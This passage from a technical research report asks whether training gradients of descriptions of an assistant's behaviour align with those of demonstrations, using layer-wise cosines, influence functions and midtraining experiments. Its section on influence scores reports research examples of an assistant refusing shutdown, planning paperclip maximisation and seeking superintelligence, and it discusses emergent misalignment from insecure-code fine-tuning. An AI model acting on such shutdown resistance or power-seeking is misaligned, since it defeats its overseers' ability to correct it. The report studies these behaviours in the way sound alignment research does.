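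The remaining 0.005 is the difference in cosine between two descriptions, so it is not necessarily the amount that the behaviour adds to the first one. If describing refusal adds 0.0025 to the cosine and describing the opposite subtracts 0.0025, the difference is also 0.005. Subtracting the control may also remove part of the behaviour's effect, because both descriptions teach the model that the assistant has a policy on medical questions, and learning this may be part of learning to refuse them. A difference of zero would therefore not show that the description has no useful effect.

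Another possibility is that the description of declining aligns better with all medical chats, whatever the assistant does in them. The researcher can check this by also comparing both descriptions with demonstrations in which the assistant gives medical advice. The numbers are again illustrative.

| | Medical refusal | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Description of declining** | 0.060 | 0.053 |
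| **Description of answering** | 0.055 | 0.056 |

The description of declining has the higher cosine with refusals, by 0.005, and the lower cosine with advice, by 0.003. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives

$$(0.060 - 0.055) - (0.053 - 0.056) = 0.008.$$

If the description of declining had instead scored 0.005 higher in both columns, the result would have been zero. The calculation removes any constant amount by which one description or one kind of chat scores higher than the other, but it does not remove extra similarity that comes from related wording in a description and its own demonstration.

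Differences this small are also detectable only if they are consistent across behaviours. With 14 behaviours, a mean difference of 0.005 would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of the difference across behaviours were below about 0.009.

The words that differ between the two descriptions are the hardest to control for because they state the behaviour. "Does not answer" and "declines" are negative, as is "can't help" in the refusal, and the model may process these expressions in similar ways even though they share few tokens. If the description of declining has the same advantage over its opposite when both are compared with the tax refusal, which uses the same reply, the cause may be negative language or refusing in general.

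The researcher can also rewrite both documents without negative words. The description could become "The assistant leaves medical questions to professionals", and the reply "A pharmacist is the best person to ask." The opposite description and reply would need equally neutral wording. If the difference remains, negative words cannot explain it.

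## Which layers carry the similarity

The comparisons so far use one cosine per pair of documents, computed across the whole model. Layers with large gradients dominate this cosine, so it can be low even when a description and a demonstration align well in another layer. A transformer language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Computing a cosine for each layer shows which layers the alignment comes from, and may help to separate shared behaviour from shared wording.

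### A weighted sum of layer cosines

Split each document's gradient into one piece per layer, and write $g^{(l)}$ for the piece that belongs to layer $l$. Dot products add up across the pieces, so

$$g_{\text{desc}} \cdot g_{\text{dem}} = \sum_l g^{(l)}_{\text{desc}} \cdot g^{(l)}_{\text{dem}} = \sum_l \|g^{(l)}_{\text{desc}}\|\,\|g^{(l)}_{\text{dem}}\|\,c_l,$$

where $c_l$ is the cosine between the two pieces for layer $l$. Dividing by the lengths of the two full gradients gives

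$$\cos(g_{\text{desc}}, g_{\text{dem}}) = \sum_l w_l\, c_l, \qquad w_l = \frac{\|g^{(l)}_{\text{desc}}\|}{\|g_{\text{desc}}\|}\cdot\frac{\|g^{(l)}_{\text{dem}}\|}{\|g_{\text{dem}}\|}.$$

As an illustration, take a model with two layers. In both documents, the first layer's gradient has length 9 and the second layer's has length 1. The cosine is 0.02 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second. The whole-model cosine is then

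$$\frac{81 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 0.5}{82} \approx 0.026.$$

The documents' gradients align strongly in the second layer, but the total cosine is close to what the first layer alone would give. If the second layer's cosine fell to zero, the total would drop only to 0.020.

The weights add up to 1 if the two gradients have the same relative lengths across layers, and to less than 1 otherwise. Suppose the description's gradient has lengths 9 and 1 in the two layers and the demonstration's has 1 and 9. The weights then sum to 18/82, or 0.22, which is the highest the whole-model cosine can be, even if the gradients point in the same direction within each layer. A low cosine can therefore mean that the two documents act mostly on different layers, rather than that their gradients point in different directions within a layer.

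The product $w_l c_l$, the layer's *contribution*, gives its share of the change in the demonstration's loss after a small step of plain gradient descent on the description. In the first example, the second layer contributes nearly a quarter of the change, despite its much higher cosine. A study should therefore report both the layer cosines, which compare directions, and the contributions, which also account for each layer's weight.

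The compressed gradients in the earlier procedure cannot be separated by layer, because each bucket mixes parameters from every layer. The researcher needs a separate set of buckets for each layer. With 32 layers and 16,384 buckets per layer, a compressed gradient takes up about 2.1 megabytes, and the 8,064 gradients of the full study take up about 17 gigabytes.

### What gradients respond to at different depths

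For one weight matrix and one position in each document, the dot product of the gradients is $(\delta \cdot \delta')(a \cdot a')$, as before, so their cosine is the cosine between the activations $a$ multiplied by the cosine between the error signals $\delta$. Activations near the input depend heavily on the words at that position, and error signals near the output depend heavily on which token comes next. An article about the medical assistant and a chat in which it refuses share few words or next tokens, so the activation cosine may be small near the input and the error-signal cosine may be small near the output.

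| Depth | Cosine between activations | Cosine between error signals | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Late | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

This is a reason to look for the similarity in the middle layers, but not evidence that it is there. The gradient of a real document is a sum over many positions.

Some of the earliest measurements come from text classifiers. Many methods for finding influential training data used only the last layer to save memory, and Yeh and colleagues argued that this gives misleading results. They trained a small convolutional network to sort news articles into four classes, then measured the average cosine between the gradients of different test articles. It was 0.035 in the word-embedding layer, 0.075 in the second layer, 0.21 in the third and 0.23 in the last. They attributed the increase to later layers containing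 logic that most examples share, which makes many examples appear to have a large influence even though they largely cancel one another out.

They tested this by removing the training examples that TracIn ranked as most helpful for a prediction and retraining the network. The network's score for the correct class fell by an average of 0.077 when the ranking used the first layer and 0.016 when it used the last. The difference was larger for BERT, an early transformer they had fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, where the score fell by 0.100 with the word embeddings and 0.013 with the last layer. Word-embedding gradients can identify helpful examples well because they also reflect each word's context, as the earlier example of "not" illustrates.

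This does not make the embedding table a good place to compare descriptions with demonstrations. When Yeh and colleagues considered only the comments with the least word overlap, the figures were 0.018 for the embeddings and 0.006 for the last layer, and the embeddings lost their advantage once they excluded common tokens. They also caution that their finding about the last layer may not apply to models that generate text. The baseline can also vary with depth. A cosine of 0.2 would have been unremarkable in the last layer of their news classifier but very high in the first.

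Influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training document had more weight, have given a similar view of a much larger language model, with 52 billion parameters. Influence was spread over lower, middle and upper layers, but its location depended on the output. It was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. It was also mostly concentrated in the middle layers when the model played a role.

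The same researchers then restricted the calculation to one third of the layers at a time. In one example, the model completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". When they used only the lower or only the upper third, the most influential document contained that phrase. With the middle third, the most influential document lacked the phrase but discussed the trade deficit, consumer confidence and personal income. This fits the argument that shared words matter most at the two ends of the network. However, the comparison covered only documents that already had high influence scores across all layers, and these scores include a correction for curvature, so a plain cosine might behave differently.

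Results from different layers can also be largely redundant. Kamat and colleagues say that the last five layers concentrate over 97% of the gradient signal that separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but in their results the first five layers work nearly as well. For the Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, a classifier was right 76.8% of the time using all layers, 75.7% using the last five and 74.6% using the first five, compared with 50% for guessing. A study therefore has to report results for the other layers before concluding that a signal found in the late layers is located there.

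### Layers that are stable under rewording

Gu and colleagues looked for layers whose gradients change little when the wording does. Their method, CIGA, selects training data using the gradients of a single layer. For five reworded versions of each target example, they computed the update that each version would cause in each layer, rescaled as in Adam. The score for a layer is

$$S_l = \hat{\mu}_l - 0.7\,\hat{\sigma}_l.$$

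Here $\mu_l$ is the average length of the updates and $\sigma_l$ measures how far the versions of one example spread around their mean. Hats mark quantities standardised across layers by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A layer scores high when its updates are large and stay similar under rewording.

The best layer was near the middle of the model on all five benchmarks. It was between layers 12 and 16 of the 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, and between layers 18 and 23 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B-Base. The next table shows how much the selected training data overlapped between versions of the same target, averaged over the benchmarks.

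| Method | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| LESS (all layers) | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| TracIn (all layers) | 49.1% | 35.7% |
| Best single layer | 56.4% | 47.0% |
| CIGA (best layer plus text embeddings) | 58.3% | 48.7% |

Most of the improvement came from restricting the gradients to one layer, not from the text embeddings. The improvement was not universal, since CIGA reached 50.0% with Qwen on the TyDi QA benchmark, while LESS reached 62.8%.

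One reason for caution in applying this to descriptions is that the score depends on gradient length as well as stability of direction. If every gradient in a layer doubles in length, both $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ double. In the extreme case where $\sigma_l$ is proportional to $\mu_l$ across layers, the two standardised values are equal and the score is $0.3\,\hat{\mu}_l$, so the layer with the longest updates scores highest. For a study of cosines, a better measure would be the average cosine between rewordings of the same document, minus the average between different documents in the same set.

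Second, the answer stayed the same in all five versions. A layer may be insensitive to changes in the instructions and still respond strongly to the words of the answer. Comparing a description with a refusal is a much harder test because all their words differ.

Hinterleitner's paraphrase-matching task, described earlier, is closer to that test. Matching with the full gradient was correct on 99.3% of 988 examples, and matching with almost any single component was about as accurate. The least accurate type of component was the key projection, one of the four weight matrices in an attention block, which averaged 90.6%. Evidence that two texts express the same content in different words is therefore present at nearly every depth.

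In a second version, he kept the paraphrased question but replaced the answer with one the model wrote. Accuracy with the full gradient fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five candidates. With 988 examples, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so this result is hardly distinguishable from chance. Among single layers, accuracy was highest near the input, lower in the middle and slightly higher again near the output. A small set of components reached about 36%, but he again chose the set for its accuracy on the same examples.

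The dip in the middle layers does not necessarily contradict Gu and colleagues' result, because the two experiments measured different things. Gu and colleagues changed the instructions and kept the answer, while the experiment that found the dip changed the answer. That experiment also required finding one particular example. Two medical refusals can share a behaviour even if neither can be identified from the other, so failing this test does not rule out a common direction for a whole set of examples.

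Hinterleitner prefers selected components to projection, and repeats this preference in a 2026 paper with Schoenegger and Roth, but the differences in accuracy are small. On the paraphrases, the best selection scored 99.8%, projection about 99.4% and the full gradient 99.3%. The best selection beat the full gradient by only about five examples. Its clearer advantage was speed, since computing the dot products for every component took 3.5 hours, against 927 hours for the comparison with projected gradients. That running time is specific to his type of projection, and CountSketch needs much less computing time. When comparing descriptions with demonstrations, the main benefit of keeping components separate is that the researcher can see where the two align.

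### What the two accounts predict

No one appears to have published a layer-by-layer profile of the similarity between descriptions and demonstrations of a behaviour. The two accounts from the start of the report give only a rough idea of what one might look like. In the table, the excess is a layer's cosine for the matching documents minus its cosine for the controls.

| Layers | Training-time account | Retrieval account | Shared wording only |
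|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Little excess | Little excess, unless the model stores the rule here | Excess if the documents share words |
| Middle | Excess where the model settles on refusing | None, or an excess where the model stores the rule | Little excess |
| Late | Possibly some excess | Little excess | Excess if the documents share next tokens |

On the training-time account, the parameters that both documents change probably come after the layers that detect a medical question and before those that choose between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Excess similarity in the middle layers that remains when the wording changes would fit this account best.

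The simplest version of the retrieval account holds that the description and the demonstration change different layers, so it predicts no excess in any layer. The two gradients would have most of their length in different layers, and the weights $w_l$ would sum to well below 1. Differences in form could also produce this pattern, so a researcher would need to check whether the pattern changes with the behaviour.

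But the retrieval account is also consistent with an excess if the model can already retrieve such rules. The excess would then be in the layers where training on the description stores the rule. These may well be the middle layers, so an excess there does not by itself show which account is right.

It would help to know independently where the model turns a medical question into a refusal. One way is to copy activations from a version of the model that refuses into one that does not, one layer at a time, and note the layer at which the answer changes. Excess similarity only in layers before that one would fit retrieval better, since the model must look up the rule before applying it, while an excess at or just after that layer would fit the training-time account better. This evidence would be only suggestive, because neighbouring layers often do overlapping work.

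The profile is more useful for detecting an effect of wording. If the excess is largest in the first and last layers and disappears when the researcher rewrites "declines" and "can't help" without negatives, wording can explain it without either account.

### Plotting the profile

A plot of the raw layer cosines would probably mislead, because the baseline may rise with depth, as it did in Yeh and colleagues' classifier. The following numbers, also illustrative, compare each of two descriptions with the same medical refusals.

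| Layers | Description of declining | Description of answering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Middle | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Late | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.002 |

The raw cosine between the gradients of a description and a demonstration is highest in the late layers, but there a description of the opposite behaviour has almost as high a cosine with the demonstration. The matching description's cosine is clearly higher than the opposite's only in the middle layers.

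The stricter comparison from the previous section also uses demonstrations in which the assistant gives medical advice. For behaviour $b$ and layer $l$, it becomes

$$E_{b,l} = \big[c_l(\text{decline}, \text{refusal}) - c_l(\text{answer}, \text{refusal})\big] - \big[c_l(\text{decline}, \text{advice}) - c_l(\text{answer}, \text{advice})\big].$$

For other behaviours, the corresponding descriptions and demonstrations replace declining and answering. The researcher averages $E_{b,l}$ over behaviours and plots the average against depth, with a confidence band based on the variation between behaviours. A second plot should use the contributions $w_l c_l$ instead of the cosines. Its values add up exactly to the whole-model difference, which was 0.008 in the earlier example, so it shows how much of that difference each layer accounts for. A third plot should show how each document's gradient length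 is divided among the layers. Expressing depth as a fraction of the total makes models with 32 and 36 layers comparable.

With 32 layers, one or two will probably pass a 5% significance test even if there is no effect. The researcher can reduce this problem by dividing the layers into early, middle and late thirds before seeing the results. To test individual layers, the researcher can flip the signs of some behaviours' entire profiles, recompute the average profile and record its largest value. With 14 behaviours, there are only 16,384 combinations of signs, so the researcher can try them all. A peak in the real profile is convincing if it exceeds the largest value from at least 95% of the combinations. Flipping whole profiles preserves the correlation between neighbouring layers, but the test assumes that positive and negative differences are equally likely when there is no effect.

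The same code should also compare each description with a paraphrase of itself. Hinterleitner's results suggest that paraphrases should align much better than unrelated descriptions at almost every depth. If they do not, the measurement probably contains a mistake, and a flat profile for descriptions and demonstrations would mean little.

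## Evidence from training effects and influence scores

The first-order formula implies that if the gradients of descriptions and demonstrations align, training on many descriptions should make the behaviour more likely. This change is easier to observe than the gradient cosine, and several groups have looked for it. Others have estimated which training documents made a model's reply more probable, or compared the gradients of chats that differ only in the user's framing.

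### Descriptions that contradict the demonstrations

Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on demonstrations and on descriptions that conflicted with the demonstrated pattern. The demonstrations were chats about 16 body parts and 16 objects, in which the assistant's reply began with "Sorry" for a body part and "Sure" for an object. In each run, they held back four body parts and four objects and trained on the other 24 chats. Models trained on these chats without the descriptions chose the right opening for 95% of the held-back items.

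The descriptions dealt with the held-back items. They told chatbots to answer questions about two of the four body parts and refuse questions about the other two, and likewise for the objects. GPT-4 wrote 200 phrasings of each instruction, because Berglund and colleagues had found that paraphrases help. For each held-back item, Meinke and Evans then compared a model trained on both kinds of document with one trained on the chats alone:

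$$\text{effect} = s\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{both}}(\text{Sure})}{p_{\text{both}}(\text{Sorry})} - \log\frac{p_{\text{chats}}(\text{Sure})}{p_{\text{chats}}(\text{Sorry})}\right).$$

Here $s$ is +1 if the described behaviour is to answer and -1 if it is to refuse. If the descriptions only made "Sure" more likely everywhere, the effect would be positive for half the items and negative for the other half, and average to roughly zero.

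Over 20 runs, the mean effect was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). Meinke and Evans equate this to raising the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%, but 3% seems too high. An effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise 1% to only about 1.8%. Reaching 3% would take an effect of about 1.1. With either figure, they are right that the effect is too weak to matter much in practice.

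They also added descriptions of the items in the chats, so the model could learn that such statements are reliable. The effect was then 0.42, with a similarly wide interval, so there is no sign that this helped.

The first-order formula applies neatly to this experiment. The logarithm of the ratio between "Sure" and "Sorry" is the loss on "Sorry" minus the loss on "Sure", so a small step on a description changes it by

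$$\eta\; g_{\text{desc}} \cdot (g_{\text{Sure}} - g_{\text{Sorry}}).$$

Each gradient on the right comes from a single word after the same prompt, so the effects of chat layout and polite phrasing largely cancel. A researcher could compute this quantity for Meinke and Evans's documents and check whether it predicts the effect for each item.

Their result alone is not enough to determine the cosine. The effect is the sum of many training steps, so even a tiny cosine could produce it if hundreds of statements all changed the model in the same direction. The model also trained on both kinds of document together, so any alignment could have developed during training, as in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment.

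### Keywords and model size

In a second experiment, Meinke and Evans tested whether shared words could explain the effect. The demonstrations were short profiles of teachers, such as "Teacher from Spain" followed by a gender, a name and an age. In some runs, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. In others, the reverse was true. The descriptions stated that nearly all the teachers in a country left out of the profiles were of one gender. For example, when most of the teachers in the French and Spanish profiles were men, a description might state that almost all teachers in Italy are women.

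A model could respond to this just by associating "Italy" with "female". The next table shows the effects when one of these links was missing, on the same logarithmic scale as before. Nearly all the effects in the full set of experiments were statistically significant.

| Change to the documents or the test | GPT-3, 0.4B | GPT-3, 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
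| The test names the capital city, not the country | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| The descriptions name only large cities, not the country | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The descriptions use words such as "women", not "female" | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

The effect usually remains, so matching exact words cannot explain all of it. But it shrinks in every case, by as much as three-quarters for Llama-2 7B when the test names the capital. Some of this reduction is reasonable under any mechanism, because a statement about teachers in Milan and Rome is weaker evidence about Italy than a statement about Italy itself. That explanation doesn't apply to the last row, where "women" means the same as "female".

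The words "women" and "female" may still have similar effects on the model's parameters. Meinke and Evans therefore also trained Llama-2 7B on profiles that gave the name before the gender, so the model had to choose a man's or a woman's name before it reached the word "Male" or "Female". The effect was 0.87, though this comes from a single training run.

This is good evidence that descriptions can influence predictions through their meaning, but it does not favour either account of how they do so. The model may have stored a fact about Italian teachers and retrieved it while writing the profile, or training on the descriptions may have changed its tendency to produce women's names after "Italy".

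Model size mattered surprisingly little. GPT-3's effect rose from 0.31 to 0.52 with more than 400 times as many parameters, and the smaller Llama-2 model had a larger effect than the bigger one. Size may matter more when the description is harder to apply. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about an invented set of rules for assigning crews to ships. Training on up to 50 million tokens of these documents did not change the behaviour of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, but it did change the behaviour of models with 12 billion or more.

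### Descriptions before demonstrations

A developer is more likely to train on descriptions first and demonstrations afterwards. Imran and colleagues used this order to train GPT-4o to behave like Axolotl, the chatbot that favours words beginning with a vowel. After training on the descriptions, GPT-4o took four of the seven sets of demonstrations to reach the point where half the words in its answers began with a vowel, compared with all seven when it had not seen the descriptions.

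The cosine at the start of training might not predict this. It estimates how far the descriptions lower the loss on Axolotl's answers, but the descriptions could also change the gradients of those answers, so that the model learns more from each later step. In the earlier calculation, a step on document $a$ changed the gradient of document $b$ by $-\eta H_b g_a$, and this change can be large even when the two gradients are perpendicular.

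*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same order to an assistant's values. Midtraining here means training on ordinary-looking documents after the model has learned language but before it learns to chat. Li and colleagues found that documents about an assistant's intended behaviour and the reasons for it affected how the model generalised from later training on chats.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted this method to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026, starting from a short list of desirable traits. One set of training data consisted of blog posts, emails, forum threads and research papers about a world in which Gemini has these traits. The other consisted of chats in which the assistant shows the traits without referring to the list. The team then tested the model in situations unlike the training chats, such as playing a therapist whose client tried to make it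 endorse a delusion, or working as an agent under pressure to break a constraint.

The chats improved behaviour on all four safety tests. The documents improved it on most of them, and often added to the improvement from the chats. The documents were much better than the chats alone at teaching the model to *state* the traits when asked what values matter. In early attempts, models trained on the documents could recall the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

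Under the retrieval account, this gap between stating a trait and showing it would appear if the model stored the description but did not look it up at the right moment. The gap would also appear if the descriptions' gradients acted mainly on parameters used to talk about values. In that case, those gradients should have a higher cosine similarity with gradients from chats that *discuss* values than with gradients from chats that show them. The description in chat form from the medical example could be used to test this.

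The later success of the documents is weaker evidence about descriptions than it seems. The team planned each document around a trait, the action through which Gemini shows it, and why that action shows it. Many of the documents therefore probably narrate particular actions and would fail the earlier test for a pure description. The team also spent weeks on versions that did not work, and changed several things at once before finding one that did.

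Many of the chats began by validating the user's feelings, and the model picked up the habit, which training on the documents largely avoided. Removing the chats that began this way reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of the model's replies, with a comparable score on the delusion test. Part of a demonstration's gradient evidently teaches such habits, and there is no reason to expect a description's gradient to share that part.

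### Replacing demonstrations with descriptions

Baines and colleagues came closer to comparing the two kinds of document directly. Their invented rulebook, the Charter, contains seven clauses that can decide which crew gets a job. Under one clause, if two crews tie on certain other measures, the job goes to the one with more deferrals that quarter. They trained the models on 190 million tokens of documents about all seven clauses, then on general chats, and finally on 8,192 chats in which the assistant assigned crews. Only five of the clauses affected the choice in those final chats.

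The next table shows how often the models followed the other two clauses, which they had met only in documents.

| Model | Without Charter documents | With Charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 26% | 37% |

About half of the documents contained worked demonstrations. Baines and colleagues removed those that demonstrated the two clauses and replaced them with the same number of tokens of general description. They report that this reduced the improvement "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. If these are the fractions that remained, GLM kept about 25 of its 34 percentage points and Gemma about 4 of its 11. If they are the fractions lost, GLM kept about 9 points and Gemma about 7. Either way, demonstrations were more effective than descriptions of the same length, and descriptions still had some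 effect.

That remaining effect may not come from description alone, because a sample of the replacement text is almost a worked example. The sample is a company memo about the deferral clause, which names two crews and explains that the crew with three deferrals must take precedence over the crew with one. Most of the experiments also used a single random seed, so the size of the difference between the models is uncertain.

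In another experiment, following the Charter and choosing the cheapest crew always led to the same answer in the final chats. GLM then followed the Charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 chats so that the assistant broke the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%. Yet the model's answers still showed knowledge of the clauses and a stated preference for following rules over making a profit.

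A few demonstrations thus affected the model's behaviour more than a very large number of descriptions, and the model could still describe the Charter afterwards. The 164 chats came last, and training on them updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their greater effect therefore cannot be converted into a ratio of cosines, and it does not show that the descriptions' gradients barely aligned with the behaviour. The result suggests measuring the cosine separately for chats about the Charter and chats that apply it.

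Other results vary widely. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model was later trained to reason. *Programming by Backprop* claims in its subtitle that "an instruction is worth 100 examples" in fine-tuning, but it studies procedures a model can execute, not the character of an assistant.

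### Influence scores for role-playing

Training experiments show the combined effect of thousands of documents, while influence functions score each document separately for its effect on a particular reply. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the previous section's layer results for a 52-billion-parameter model. It also examines three replies in which an assistant seemed to play a dangerous AI.

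In the first reply, the assistant refuses to be shut down and says it enjoys living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages were largely science fiction about AI systems that behave like living things, often with a desire to survive. The highest-ranked passage was a scene in which a spacecraft's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they have to leave.

The other two replies were a plan for making as many paperclips as possible and a statement that the assistant's goal was to become superintelligent. For both, the top passages were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. These articles describe the behaviour, whereas the stories that dominated the earlier reply's list demonstrate it. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned to play these roles both by imitating examples and from explicit descriptions.

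This is the best published evidence that a description in an article can push a large model toward a matching reply in a chat. However, the articles and replies share a topic as well as a behaviour. Many of the passages for the paperclip plan discuss a well-known thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips. An article arguing that no AI would act this way might have scored just as highly, and Grosse and colleagues did not test such articles as controls. They also computed the gradients on the pretrained model, although the replies came from a fine-tuned assistant.

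In the smaller model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages were by contrast mostly unrelated in meaning to the reply but shared words with it. One of the top passages for the paperclip plan was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. Cosines in a model this small may therefore reflect little except shared wording. Meinke and Evans found effects beyond keywords in small models, but they trained on many paraphrases of each statement, whereas each influence score covers a single document.

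Grosse and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that would be easy to adapt. They wrote statements about an invented president and measured each statement's influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff" for the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Rewording a statement hardly changed its influence as long as the office came before the name. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the office altogether did not change it, so the remaining influence evidently came from the name alone.

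Word order might also matter for descriptions of behaviours. In a chat, the medical question comes before the refusal. "When a user asks a medical question, the assistant declines" keeps that order, while "The assistant declines when a user asks a medical question" reverses it. If order matters as much here as it did for Astrobia, the first description should align better with the refusal. A researcher should include both versions, because otherwise an apparent difference between two behaviours could come from clause order.

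### Why an influence score is not a cosine

The influence of a training document on a demonstration is approximately

$$I = g_{\text{dem}}^\top\,(G + \lambda I_d)^{-1}\,g_{\text{doc}}.$$

Here $G$ is an estimate of the curvature of the training loss, $I_d$ is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable. Without the middle factor, the expression would be the ordinary dot product. The inverse gives more weight to directions where the loss is flat, because a document can move the parameters further in those directions before other documents pull them back.

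In an example with two parameters, the demonstration's gradient is (3, 1) and $G + \lambda I_d$ is diagonal with entries 30 and 1, so the loss curves much more sharply along the first parameter.

| Document | Gradient | Gradient cosine with the demonstration | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 0.95 | 9/30 = 0.3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.32 | 1 |
| C | (0, 2) | 0.32 | 2 |

Document A has by far the highest cosine and the lowest influence. Documents B and C have the same cosine, but C has twice the influence because its gradient is twice as long. An article could therefore appear at the top of Grosse and colleagues' list even if the raw cosine between its gradient and the reply's were close to zero. Their scores also cover only the MLP layers, not the attention layers.

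For the smaller model, Grosse and colleagues compared influence scores with plain dot products, using 100,000 passages. One test used the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index." Of the 50 passages with the highest influence, 36 contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation". Only 10 of the 50 passages with the highest dot products did, and the top one was a glossary of terms for damaged cars. For the reply about being shut down, the passage with the highest dot product came from a craft tutorial.

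Some of these irrelevant passages may have ranked highly just because their gradients were long. Cosine similarity would correct for that but not for steep directions that many documents share, which is a good reason to report a curvature-scaled version as well.

### The same code with two framings

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) tests whether demonstrations with the same reply produce different gradients in different contexts. It studies *emergent misalignment*, the finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This does not happen if the user in the training chats explains that the insecure code is for teaching or research, even though the assistant writes identical code.

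Giordani used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and computed gradients only for the output projection of the last attention block. After mean-centring, gradients from chats with the same framing often had positive cosines, while those from chats with different framings were often perpendicular or had negative cosines. He interprets this as evidence that the two data sets push the model in different and potentially opposing directions.

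Shared answer words cannot explain why chats with the same framing grouped together so clearly, because the model has to predict the same tokens in both data sets. The chats would not have grouped this way unless the framing had a consistent effect on the gradients.

The claim of opposition is much weaker. If he subtracted the mean of both data sets together, the centring alone would produce opposition, as in the earlier example. The cosines before centring would show whether the gradients actually oppose each other. A raw cosine of 0.9 between the two framings would mean that both mostly train the model to write this code and differ only in a small part.

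It is also uncertain whether the difference comes from the user's intent. Giordani points out that the prompts have similar length and layout, but the educational ones must contain extra words about teaching or research, and these words affect the activations used to compute the gradient. A useful control would add an equally long explanation that leaves the intent unchanged, such as that the code is for a company's website. If those chats grouped with the ordinary insecure code, the gradients would probably reflect what the request implies about the assistant's behaviour. If they formed a third group, different wording would be enough to explain the result.

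## What a high or low similarity would show

A researcher could measure the gradient cosine for the medical assistant, then test for transfer by training a model on the descriptions and checking whether refusals become more probable. The cosine counts as high if its disattenuated value is clearly above the values for the controls, such as the description of an assistant that answers medical questions. The cosine can be high or low, and transfer can occur or not, so there are four possible results.

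| | Transfer | No transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **High cosine** | The description and the refusal change some of the same parameters. This fits both accounts. | The shared effect is too small to change replies, or it comes from wording that the controls missed. |
| **Low cosine before training** | Small effects add up, or the overlap develops during training. This also fits both accounts. | The model has stored the rule without using it, or has not learned it. |

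The cosine could be high without transfer, because it ignores the lengths of the gradients. If the probability of "Sorry" rises from 1% to 2%, the model still gives medical advice almost every time. Meinke and Evans found an effect about this small. Transfer should therefore be measured in probabilities first and in replies second, since the gradients only predict a change in probability.

A low cosine without transfer is the easiest result to believe, because models often store facts they cannot use. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model trained on invented biographies predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, it answered almost none of the questions about the other half. Varying the wording of the biographies during pretraining helped. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026)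 separates "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which the model can only recall. A linear readout's accuracy in recovering a fact before fine-tuning predicted generalisation better than recall did.

Two extra checks would show what went wrong in this case. If the model cannot state the rule when asked, it has not learned the description. If it can state the rule but gives medical advice even with the rule in its prompt, it cannot apply the rule. If it passes both checks but still gives medical advice after training when the rule is not in its prompt, what it learned from the description has not transferred to its behaviour.

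### From a high cosine to the training-time account

It is tempting to treat a high cosine as evidence that training on the description changes the refusing behaviour itself. The argument needs five premises:

1. The description and the refusal have a higher gradient cosine than the controls.
2. The excess comes from the behaviour, not from wording or format.
3. A small training step on the description therefore makes the refusal more probable, through parameters that both documents change.
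4. Those parameters produce refusals directly, rather than storing a rule that the model looks up.
5. The same is true for enough of the training run to explain the final behaviour.

The controls test premises 1 and 2, and premise 3 then follows from the first-order formula. A researcher can check premise 5 by repeating the measurement during training. The measurement does not support premise 4, and there is good reason to doubt it. If a model refuses because it looks up a stored rule, the probability of refusing depends on the weights that store the rule. The refusal's gradient covers every weight that affects this probability, so it includes those weights too.

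A model with three adjustable numbers illustrates the problem. Let $s$ be how strongly it has stored the rule about medical questions, $r$ how strongly it applies stored rules when it answers, and $b$ its direct tendency to refuse medical questions. The log-odds of a refusal are

$$z = b + r s.$$

The gradient of the refusal's loss with respect to $(s, r, b)$ is proportional to $-(r, s, 1)$. Before any training on the description, $s$ is 0, so the gradient is proportional to $-(r, 0, 1)$. A description that only stores the rule has gradient $-(1, 0, 0)$, and one that only strengthens the tendency to refuse has gradient $-(0, 0, 1)$.

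| How strongly the model applies stored rules ($r$) | Cosine if the description only stores the rule | Cosine if it only strengthens the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

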